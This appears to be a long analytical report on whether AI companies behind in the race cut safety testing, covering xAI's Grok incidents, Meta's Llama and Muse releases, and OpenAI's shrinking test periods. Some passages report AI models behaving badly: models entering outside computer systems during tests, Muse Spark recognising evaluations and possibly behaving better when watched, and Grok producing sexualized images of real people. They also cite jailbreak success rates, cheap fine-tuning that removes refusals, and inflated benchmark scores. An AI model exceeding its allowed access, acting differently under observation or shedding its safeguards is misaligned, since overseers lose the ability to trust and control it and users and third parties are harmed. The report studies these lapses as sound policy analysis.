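SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, the day the model launched. But Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported a day later that the model had shipped without a model card. SpaceXAI may have published the card after the launch and given it the launch date, or Forkast may have missed it. The card existed by August 17, when SpaceXAI revised it and corrected several results, including those for honesty and self-harm.

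Grok 4.6 was safer than its predecessor in some respects and less safe in others. It complied with 0.04 percent of standard jailbreaks, down from 0.73 percent, and refused every dangerous request in SpaceXAI's own tests on biological and chemical weapons. But on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, it complied 3.9 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent, and its dishonesty rate nearly tripled to 1.9 percent. SpaceXAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model to test for hacking abilities, and said their results agreed with its own.

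| Release | Launch | Date on the card | Documentation lag | Position in model quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days | Level with the leader |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | 6 days | Behind |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | None, if the date is right | Level or behind, depending on the index |

The last entry is uncertain because the indices rank Grok 4.6 differently. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that the model scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below the leader. Epoch AI's index put it clearly behind.

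The longest delay came when xAI was closest to its leading rivals in model quality, which is the opposite of what the claim about trailing companies predicts. xAI had been no more open when its models were weaker. Nolan noted that it had also released earlier versions of Grok without publishing any safety tests. The later improvement is more consistent with legal pressure and public criticism than with any change in xAI's competitive position.

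SpaceXAI has kept up a fast schedule since. It launched Grok 4.7 on September 21 with what Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) called safety upgrades. Grok 4.8 was still in training on November 10. Musk attributed the longer wait partly to a rewrite of the company's software, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), so the wait is not evidence of longer safety testing.

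### Two failures in Grok's instructions

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation. The company can change it in minutes without retraining the model. xAI relied heavily on system prompts for safety, and twice in 2025 a change to the system prompt for Grok on X led to serious incidents.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had altered the bot's system prompt without authorization, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The person had bypassed xAI's review process for such edits, and no technical barrier stopped an employee from acting alone. The company promised to add one, set up round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing its system prompts. If xAI's account is accurate, the incident was a failure of internal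 security and had little to do with xAI being behind OpenAI.

The second failure is harder to separate from xAI's choices. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please", Axios reported. Willison (2025) pointed to an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In a post-mortem published on July 12, xAI blamed different instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of causing offense. Either way, nobody seems to have tested the new instructions on enough hostile posts before they went live, although such a test needs no specialists and could take an afternoon.

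Willison also relayed an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation, because small prompt changes do not push other companies' models into Nazism. On this view, xAI had done too little to build resistance into the model itself. xAI's model card for Grok 4 partly supports him, since it describes system prompt instructions as the company's "primary safeguard" against tendencies such as deception and bias, and a bad instruction can undo that kind of safeguard.

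xAI apologized for the July posts. It did not postpone Grok 4, which it presented the following evening in an hour-long demonstration that never mentioned them. The new model soon showed a related fault. Asked for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the internet, found jokes about the incident and answered "MechaHitler". xAI fixed this by editing the prompt again. A delay of a week might have exposed the problem, although a tester would have needed to think of asking such an odd question.

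In its August framework, xAI presented public use as part of its approach to safety. It wrote that people could scrutinize Grok on X, that the company monitored these exchanges and responded rapidly, and that this was an "accelerant" for finding and reducing risks. Millions of users will find faults that a small team misses, but those users also suffer the harm, and the approach cannot work for dangers that do damage before anyone notices.

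### Sexualized images on X

The third incident came from a product decision. In December 2025, xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph. Users asked Grok to undress real women or put them in sexual poses, and it often produced the images. During a 24-hour period in early January, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from Grok's account. The five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

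The fullest account of how this happened is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. X normally finds child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones. A picture that Grok has just edited is new, so it has no match in the database and does not trigger the filter. xAI had not added an adequate check to the image generator.

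People inside X and xAI knew about the danger. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. One person who worked with the image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of them. A June post about the problem got more than 27 million views. xAI would have learned little from more testing, since it had about six months of warning before it gave the tool to far more people.

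On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British government replied that this turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". X later said it would stop users from making images of real people in revealing clothing wherever that was illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post found that Americans could still make such images in the app. xAI began recruiting more safety staff. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, that Grok was supposed to refuse anything illegal, and that xAI immediately fixed the fault when someone manipulated Grok into producing images it should have refused. Manipulation could explain an occasional failure, but not thousands of images an hour in response to ordinary requests.

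Regulators in several countries opened investigations, but users did not abandon Grok. Average daily downloads of its app from January 1 to 19 were 72 percent higher than in the same part of December, and the app rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT into Apple's top ten. The scandal may not have caused the rise, since xAI was also promoting a new model. The gain doesn't seem to have lasted. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* cites data showing that the app's average daily users fell by 28 percent between April and July 2026. Still, xAI's managers would have seen little sign in January that carelessness drives customers away. A company that expects to lose few customers after an accident has less reason to slow down, whether it is ahead or behind.

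### What former staff say about motive

The Post's sources describe heavy pressure to gain users. After Musk left his government job in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices and promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to Grok. He was sensitive about Grok's low place in the app rankings. Within weeks xAI released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion instructed to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. The company had originally told staff to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that Grok would not learn to produce more, but it had dropped that rule by that summer.

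For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The team's job was to prevent major harms such as the construction of cyberweapons, so it would not necessarily have handled photographs edited to undress people. A small group of senior leaders shared responsibility for product safety, AI safety and the model's behavior. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, the same month xAI added image editing to X.

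Other former employees spoke to The Verge, whose report The Decoder summarizes in *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One complaint was that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and had shipped nothing fundamentally new. One person claimed that the company had "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. The "zero safety" claim is an exaggeration, since xAI had by then published several sets of test results and deployed filters for biological weapons. People who have left a company after a dispute may also remember it unkindly. But the former employees interviewed by The Verge and the Post describe much the same priorities, and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions.

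On February 11, 2026, after two co-founders had left, Musk told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" and that whoever moves faster will lead, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). His remarks support the idea of a race, but he was not talking about safety, and the head of a leading company could have said the same.

A lawsuit may produce better evidence. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company wrongfully fired him in September 2025 because he kept complaining that it was neglecting safety in developing Grok. He says he was fired shortly before he was due to present on safety to xAI's leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the suit in June. No court has found the allegations true. If they are, managers overruled an objection they had heard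 several times, which would be stronger evidence than a late document.

### Catch-up pressure or Musk's convictions

xAI may have taken less care with safety because it was behind and wanted users quickly. Another plausible explanation is that Musk believes a chatbot should have few restrictions, and that xAI would have behaved in much the same way if it had been ahead. He presented Grok from the beginning as an edgy, "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he considered "woke".

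Each reading explains some things better than the other. A dislike of censorship doesn't explain a framework that was three months late or a safety team of three, because testing a model for dangerous abilities restricts nobody's speech. Haste explains these lapses, but so does indifference. But a company that was only in a hurry would not need to write instructions for a jealous companion. It would also have had good reason to stop Grok from undressing real people in images once governments were threatening to ban X, yet xAI kept the feature where it believed the law allowed it.

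xAI's lawsuit against another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, has something for both readings. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the company objects to revealing trade secrets, a competitor's worry, and also to what it regards as forced speech.

Grok 4 is the most useful release for distinguishing between the explanations, because xAI had just caught up in model quality. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* quotes an outside tester who found it strong in mathematics and programming. If weak models had made xAI careless, it should have handled this launch better than earlier ones. But xAI released Grok 4 a day after the antisemitic posts and did not publish its model card until six weeks later. Musk's convictions would explain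 the lack of improvement, but so would xAI's small share of users, which a good model does not change immediately. xAI had also planned the launch while its models were still behind. Grok 4 is therefore evidence against the claim that trailing in model quality made xAI careless, but it does not show whether trailing in product use did.

Internal records of launch decisions would help most, and Kim's case could reveal some. If managers turned down safety work because it would take too long, that would suggest the race was the cause, whereas fear of making Grok refuse more would suggest Musk's influence. It would also help to see how xAI behaved under a different chief executive while still behind, or under Musk with Grok as the most used chatbot, but neither has happened. On the present evidence, the push for users probably explains why xAI loosened its rules on sexual content in 2025, and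 Musk's views explain why it was so slow to tighten them again.

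## Meta's release standards from Llama to Muse Spark

Meta's position in model quality has changed more than the other four companies' positions have. Its best model was clearly behind the leader's in 2023, nearly level with it in 2024, far behind again by 2025 and closer in 2026. If falling behind makes a company less careful, Meta should have been most careful in the summer of 2024 and much less careful with the releases that followed.

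| Release | Position (Epoch AI's index) | Safety tests Meta reported | Access | Safety account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, February 2023 | No score | Toxic language, bias, repeating falsehoods | Weights for approved researchers, then a leak | About three pages of a paper |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 12.6 behind | Red-teaming by over 350 people, about 2,000 hostile prompts | Weights for almost anyone | About a dozen pages of a paper |
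| Llama 3 and 3.1, April and July 2024 | Level after 3.1 | Red-teaming, trials of help with hacking and with chemical and biological attacks | Weights for almost anyone | Model cards, then roughly ten pages of a paper |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | 11.6 behind | Much the same subjects, almost no results | Weights for almost anyone | Brief model card |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | 6.0 behind | Chemical, biological and hacking dangers, loss of control, jailbreaks | Closed | Report of more than 150 pages |
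| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | 7.3 behind in August | "Most severe risks" under Meta's framework | Weights, with some commercial limits | Model card, full report to follow |

### Giving away what rivals sell

A trailing company loses little by giving its model away, since few customers would have paid for it, but the release can greatly reduce the leader's profit. Suppose, with invented prices, that the leader charges $10 to process an amount of text that costs it $2 in computing. Once a slightly weaker model is free, any firm with servers can offer it, and competition pushes its price down towards $2. The leader can then charge about $2 plus whatever its better quality is worth to the customer. If the better quality is worth $3, the leader's price falls to about $5 and its profit on the text drops from $8 to about $3.

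Meta could afford this strategy because it makes its money from advertising. Time reported that the strategy had put Meta's competitors under financial pressure and won it many fans in the software world. Those fans also build tools and improvements that Meta can use. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system that could restrict what Meta built, according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*.

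Releasing a model's weights openly is riskier than selling access to it, even when the company doesn't rush, because the company can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them. People can remove the safeguards with only fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples in which the model complies with harmful requests. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed them from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. The model then refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests on two sets of tests.

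Zuckerberg argues that openness makes AI safer. In 2024 he said that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors in check, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* In an August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find its flaws and everyone can easily upgrade to the fixed version. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

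This argument is fairly persuasive about hacking, where the skill an attacker uses to find a flaw also helps the defender find it. But the comparison with software fails for upgrades, because someone who downloaded a model to misuse it won't switch to a fixed version the way people who rely on a program do. The argument is weaker still for biological weapons, since extra computing power doesn't give a government a vaccine on the day of an outbreak. Zuckerberg points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a serious problem. He proposes tighter control of physical materials and a change of strategy if harmful cases begin to appear, though that change would affect Meta's next model and not the ones people already have.

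Meta was already open with its AI work before it fell behind, so falling behind was not why it started. It had been publishing AI research and models for about a decade, and in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, it gave researchers the weights of a large language model called OPT. Zuckerberg published his best-known defense of open models in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 had just brought Meta level with the leaders. But Meta was clearly behind in 2023, when he first offered open weights to businesses, so being behind may have made openness more attractive.

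### From Llama 1 to Llama 3.1

Meta announced Llama 1 on February 24, 2023. It approved researchers for access case by case and required them to agree not to use the model commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. The model had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, which was more acceptable for researchers than for the general public. Staged access works poorly for weights because a single recipient who breaks the rules can make them public.

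Five months later Meta gave the weights of Llama 2 to almost anyone, including businesses. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed permission. Meta had done far more safety work this time. It trained the chat version to refuse harmful requests, enlisted more than 350 people to red-team it and had people grade its answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts.

Meta also held back the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, explaining in its paper that it had lacked the time to red-team the model sufficiently. Companies seldom document a choice between speed and testing so clearly. Meta evidently did not want to move its launch date, but it released only the versions it considered sufficiently tested. It gave up little by holding this one back, since larger and smaller versions were ready. Still, a careless company as far behind as Meta was would probably have released it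 too.

Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 would help people do harm. In one trial, 62 of its employees, half of them security experts, attempted hacking challenges with and without the model. In another, pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and some with Llama as well. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either trial, although trials this small can miss a moderate one.

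Meta did its most thorough testing of the Llama years when it was level with the leader, as we would expect if companies take more risks when they fall behind. But its testing had also improved a great deal between Llama 1 and Llama 2, while it was behind. Other developers were running similar trials by 2024, and rising industry standards would explain the changes in Meta's testing equally well.

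### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Llama 4 fits the claim better than any other Meta release. Meta launched two versions, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday, April 5, 2025. The Information had reported that Meta postponed the launch at least twice because the models did poorly at reasoning and mathematics. Zuckerberg said Meta launched on a weekend because that was when Llama 4 was ready. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, said that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and that the services hosting them would need several days to get everything working. These statements suggest that Meta rushed at the end, but the earlier postponements suggest that it was not willing to release the models regardless of how well they performed.

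Meta advertised that Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, which runs the Arena leaderboard based on users' votes. That score put Maverick in second place, but it came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Voters liked its long, chatty, emoji-filled answers. Meta disclosed the tuning in small print, and the public could download only the ordinary version. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and changed its rules. The ordinary version later ranked 32nd.

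According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), Meta had also tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the launch. LMArena disputes the paper's conclusions. Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, one would have received a flattering score by chance.

An anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum made the more serious charge that Meta's managers had proposed mixing test questions into the training data to hit their targets. Al-Dahle said it was "simply not true" that Meta had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, had left to start his own company by January 2026, when he told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account supports the complaint about selective presentation but doesn't confirm the charge about test questions.

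Inflated scores are dishonest about a model's capability, but they don't show that Meta cut safety testing. A company could tune a model to appeal to voters and still test it thoroughly for dangerous abilities. The episode is evidence of motive, because it shows how badly Meta wanted to look competitive when it wasn't. Meta's safety publications are more relevant. For Llama 3.1, Meta described its trials and discussed the results. The Llama 4 model card covered much the same subjects but gave almost no results, and no research paper followed.

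Meta's disclosure therefore declined after its competitive position did, although OpenAI, which was not far behind, disclosed even less about GPT-4.1 that month. Meta had launched Llama 3 with only a model card too, and published the paper three months later with Llama 3.1. The decline may also reflect a lack of interest in writing a long paper about Llama 4 after its poor reception.

Meta never released the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, which it had previewed in April 2025 while still training it. This was probably because the model was not good enough, rather than out of caution about safety. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta had also lost its lead in open-weight models to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and releasing a disappointing model would not have regained that lead. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel,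 Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) describes the loss as the real wake-up call for the company.

### Muse Spark and a longer safety account

Zuckerberg responded to the failure of Llama 4 by rebuilding Meta's whole AI organization (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI. According to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), the purpose was to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and the best people from its safety, evaluations and alignment laboratory. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

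The new organization's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026. Meta kept its weights closed and used it to run the Meta AI assistant. Meta presumably planned much of the safety work while Llama 4 Maverick was still its best public model, when the company was further behind than at any other time on record.

On launch day Meta also announced a new version of its safety framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The earlier version, which Meta had described as a first iteration, covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control. In it, Meta promises a safety report for every frontier release, open or closed, that details the time spent on tests and the access outside evaluators had. If Meta keeps that promise, outsiders will not have to rely on leaks to learn how long testing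 took.

The new framework isn't stricter throughout. The first version's instruction for a high-risk model was "do not release" until Meta had reduced the danger, while the new one is "deploy with mitigations". These are nearly the same in practice, since both require Meta to reduce the danger before launch. The rule for a critical-risk model changed more. Meta had said it would stop development, but it may now continue if the risks are "within acceptable levels". Other developers have also retreated from pledges to pause. Wang, the chief AI officer, approves releases and also runs the lab that builds the models.

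Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated April 28, so if Meta first published it that day, it came out 20 days after the model's launch. On launch day, Meta had described its findings in general terms, without figures. The report for the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, is dated July 9, the day that version launched (Meta, 2026). Meta also wrote a separate report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, for a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together.

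In the first report, Meta said that before adding safeguards it could not rule out that Muse Spark would materially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model "high risk". Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it set up systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over time. With these safeguards in place, it judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". The deployed system refused 98 percent of dangerous requests on one biology test, compared with 95.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4 percent for GPT-5.4.

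Muse Spark performed worse when the attacker was persistent or when the model had tools to act with. The figures are the percentages of attacks or harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Kind of attack | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks for help with hacking | 9.0 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| Jailbreaks that adapt over several messages | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
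| Harmful tasks that need several steps | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Hidden instructions in the material it reads | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Meta argued that the results in the last two rows were a baseline for the future, because users could not yet connect the model to outside tools. That defense was reasonable in April. An outside red team also found a few working jailbreaks. Meta fixed most of them in its assistant before launch, so it evidently launched with some known weaknesses, as developers near the front of the field also do.

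Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any other model the group had examined. This limits what can be concluded from the good scores, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. In a follow-up, Meta found some effect on behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or decided the launch.

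Despite these weaknesses, Meta disclosed far more about Muse Spark than about any Llama model, and it rose in the AI Safety Index, an outside scorecard of developers' safety practices. A company that became less cautious as it fell behind would have disclosed less and dropped in the index.

### Closed models, then open ones again

Meta soon returned to open releases. On August 10, 2026, it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) noted that Meta had struggled to keep up with rivals that had not taken the open approach. On October 12, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a much stronger model. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's claim that this model matches ChatGPT and Claude. On October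 15, Meta released an open-weight version of the older Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

Commercial secrecy explains this order of events well, since it fits a company that had become more protective of its best work but still wanted the benefits of openness. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that giving away a model did not give away a massive advantage over the next best one. By August 2026 he called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". Meta then kept Muse Spark 1.2 to itself for about ten weeks and opened it after launching two newer models. It sells access to Muse Wonder through its API and through subscriptions to its coding tool.

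Meta still had its older motive for openness. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg presented open models as critical to challenging Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Muse Spark Open can't reduce Meta's sales of Muse Wonder by much, and it may draw developers away from those competitors.

The October release is harder to explain by caution. If Meta had closed Muse Spark because the model was dangerous, it should have wanted strong assurance before opening a successor. Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 had both reached the "high risk" level before safeguards were applied, and two of the main safeguards, detecting persistent misuse and monitoring suspicious users, don't work when people run the model on their own computers. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training for this reason, and that the model met the thresholds for release in a newer framework. But people who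 download a model can train away its refusals, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for fine-tuning it on the day of the release. The important test is therefore how dangerous the model is after someone has retrained it to comply. Meta's announcement doesn't mention such a test, and Meta promised the full evaluation report for later, when nobody could undo the release.

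Meta could reply that a determined person would gain little, because comparable open models already existed. Its April report partly supports this. On tests of the hardest steps in making biological weapons, Muse Spark scored 50.0 and the best of three open models scored 56.3. On the chemical weapons version, Muse Spark scored higher, 66.7 to 53.3. These scores are for the first Muse Spark, and version 1.2 is more capable. The argument also gets weaker as more companies use it, because each open release is then used to justify the next.

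Caution may still have played a part in keeping Muse Wonder closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang cited security as well as performance. But security and secrecy are both reasons to keep a model closed, so Wang's statement doesn't show how much each mattered.

New leadership explains the long safety reports better than it explains the closed weights. The people who came from Scale AI had run safety evaluations professionally, and Meta's reports became much fuller after they arrived. But Zuckerberg was in charge both when Meta opened its best models and when it closed them, and his statements about openness had changed within weeks of the overhaul.

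The law also explains some of the disclosure. California's SB 53 had been in force for three months when Muse Spark came out, but it does not require anyone to keep weights closed. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that open-source models are exempt from some of the EU AI Act's paperwork, but that the exemption does not cover frontier models. As Meta's models improved, releasing them openly therefore saved it less legal work, but this is at most a small reason to close them.

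In August Zuckerberg also limited his own authority over releases. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. The promise has some value, although he controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

In the same essay, he reasoned much like people fear companies that are behind will. He wrote that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to American leadership, and that falling behind would almost certainly be worse for national security than any specific problem AI causes. He acknowledged that taking longer over new risks might be safer when American labs lead by more than a few months. His argument was about the United States and China, but a company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic also has its own reasons to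 oppose delays. Meta's record of acting on this reasoning is mixed. It tested Muse Spark at length while far behind, then released the weights of Muse Spark's successor before publishing the full safety report.

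## What leaders and more patient trailing companies did

Google, xAI and Meta were each behind, in model quality or usage, when they made some of their most criticized releases. That proves little without a comparison, because leading companies may be just as careless. If OpenAI also cut its safety testing while it led, falling behind can't fully explain haste. If some trailing companies waited until their products were ready, being behind is not enough to make a company rush.

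### OpenAI's testing times

OpenAI's testing times are the best available data series for a leading company, although most of the figures come from anonymous insiders. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025 it was giving testers only days to examine its reasoning model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The extra time had been useful for GPT-4, because testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities two months into their work, according to Windows Central.

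OpenAI tested GPT-4o in the spring of 2024, soon after adopting a protocol for catastrophic dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The model was the first big chance to apply the protocol, but the company's leaders had already set a launch date in May. OpenAI sent invitations to a launch party before the testing began, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one insider said in a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished.

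OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the company didn't want to repeat it. His team had rehearsed for weeks and booked evaluators in several cities so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. He had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback gave the public some protection while allowing OpenAI to keep its launch date. Meta's decision to withhold one size of Llama 2 and release the others had a similar effect.

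OpenAI was slow to publish the results, too. It launched GPT‑4o on May 13, 2024, but the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, 87 days later. If OpenAI published no earlier card, the delay was more than twice as long as xAI's for Grok 4.

Swan's *Safety Versus Profits*, citing the same Financial Times report, says that some testers had less than a week to test o3. One of them called the haste "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". The evaluation group METR had three weeks, but with an earlier version of the model, and it warned that more thorough testing would probably reveal further abilities or risks. A former OpenAI employee called testing earlier versions bad practice. OpenAI replied that they were "basically identical" to what it released. OpenAI had also promised to train special versions of its models to find out how much they could help a determined attacker. Steven Adler,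 a former OpenAI safety researcher, doubted that it was doing this for its most advanced models.

Testing time probably fell by less than these figures suggest, because they measure different things. The six months for GPT-4 cover all of its testing, the week for GPT-4o covers only the tests for catastrophic dangers, and the days for o3 are how long some testers had. But even METR's three weeks are about a ninth of six months.

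OpenAI also had a respectable reason to test faster. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, so it needs automated tests to keep up. Experts then look more closely where the results call for it. Automated tests can repeat in hours what once took people weeks. They are less good at finding dangers nobody has thought of, and the framework treats any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

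The table compares the reported times with OpenAI's position on Epoch AI's index of model quality, where a gap of less than three points is effectively a tie.

| Release | Reported testing time | OpenAI's position in model quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | Well ahead |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for catastrophic dangers | Roughly level (1.2 points behind in July) |
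| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers, three weeks for METR | 2.0 points behind just before, ahead afterward |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Unknown | 2.8 points behind just before |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown, but OpenAI delayed parts of the work for several weeks | 0.8 points behind in August |

OpenAI shortened its tests drastically even though it was never clearly behind in model quality on these dates and ChatGPT was the most used chatbot through 2025. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Google, Meta and xAI. Of the three, only Google was close in model quality.

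GPT-4 had no serious rival during its six months of testing, but by the spring of 2024 OpenAI had lost its lead. Shorter tests would fit what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for a leader whose rivals are catching up. But OpenAI had also gained experience and was releasing models more often, and either change would have shortened testing even without competitors.

### The code red of December 2025

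OpenAI felt behind in late 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. On December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had raised its own alarm over ChatGPT three years earlier. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents.

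OpenAI also seems to have hurried its next model. The Verge reported that the company had moved GPT-5.2 forward from later in December to December 9 (cited in Sun, 2025), and it came out on December 11. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI must have begun work on GPT-5.2 well before Gemini 3 appeared but could still have brought the launch forward.

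OpenAI gained at most 20 days, if it had originally planned to launch on the last day of the month. The crucial question, whether those days came out of safety testing, remains unanswered. There is evidence that Google lowered its standards during its code red, but nothing comparable has emerged about OpenAI's. The memo may even have reduced one risk, since agents that act on their own can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions.

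OpenAI lost less ground than Altman expected. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that the company hoped to end the code red in January. The episode supports the claim that companies rush their products when they feel they are losing, but it doesn't show that they cut back on safety to do so.

### A slowdown near the front

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered outside computer systems during tests. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best models that summer and Google and Meta were clearly behind, so both leading and trailing companies had these lapses.

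OpenAI responded by slowing down. It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The new monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Forlini notes that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. The slowdown was limited, since smaller training runs and most product work continued.

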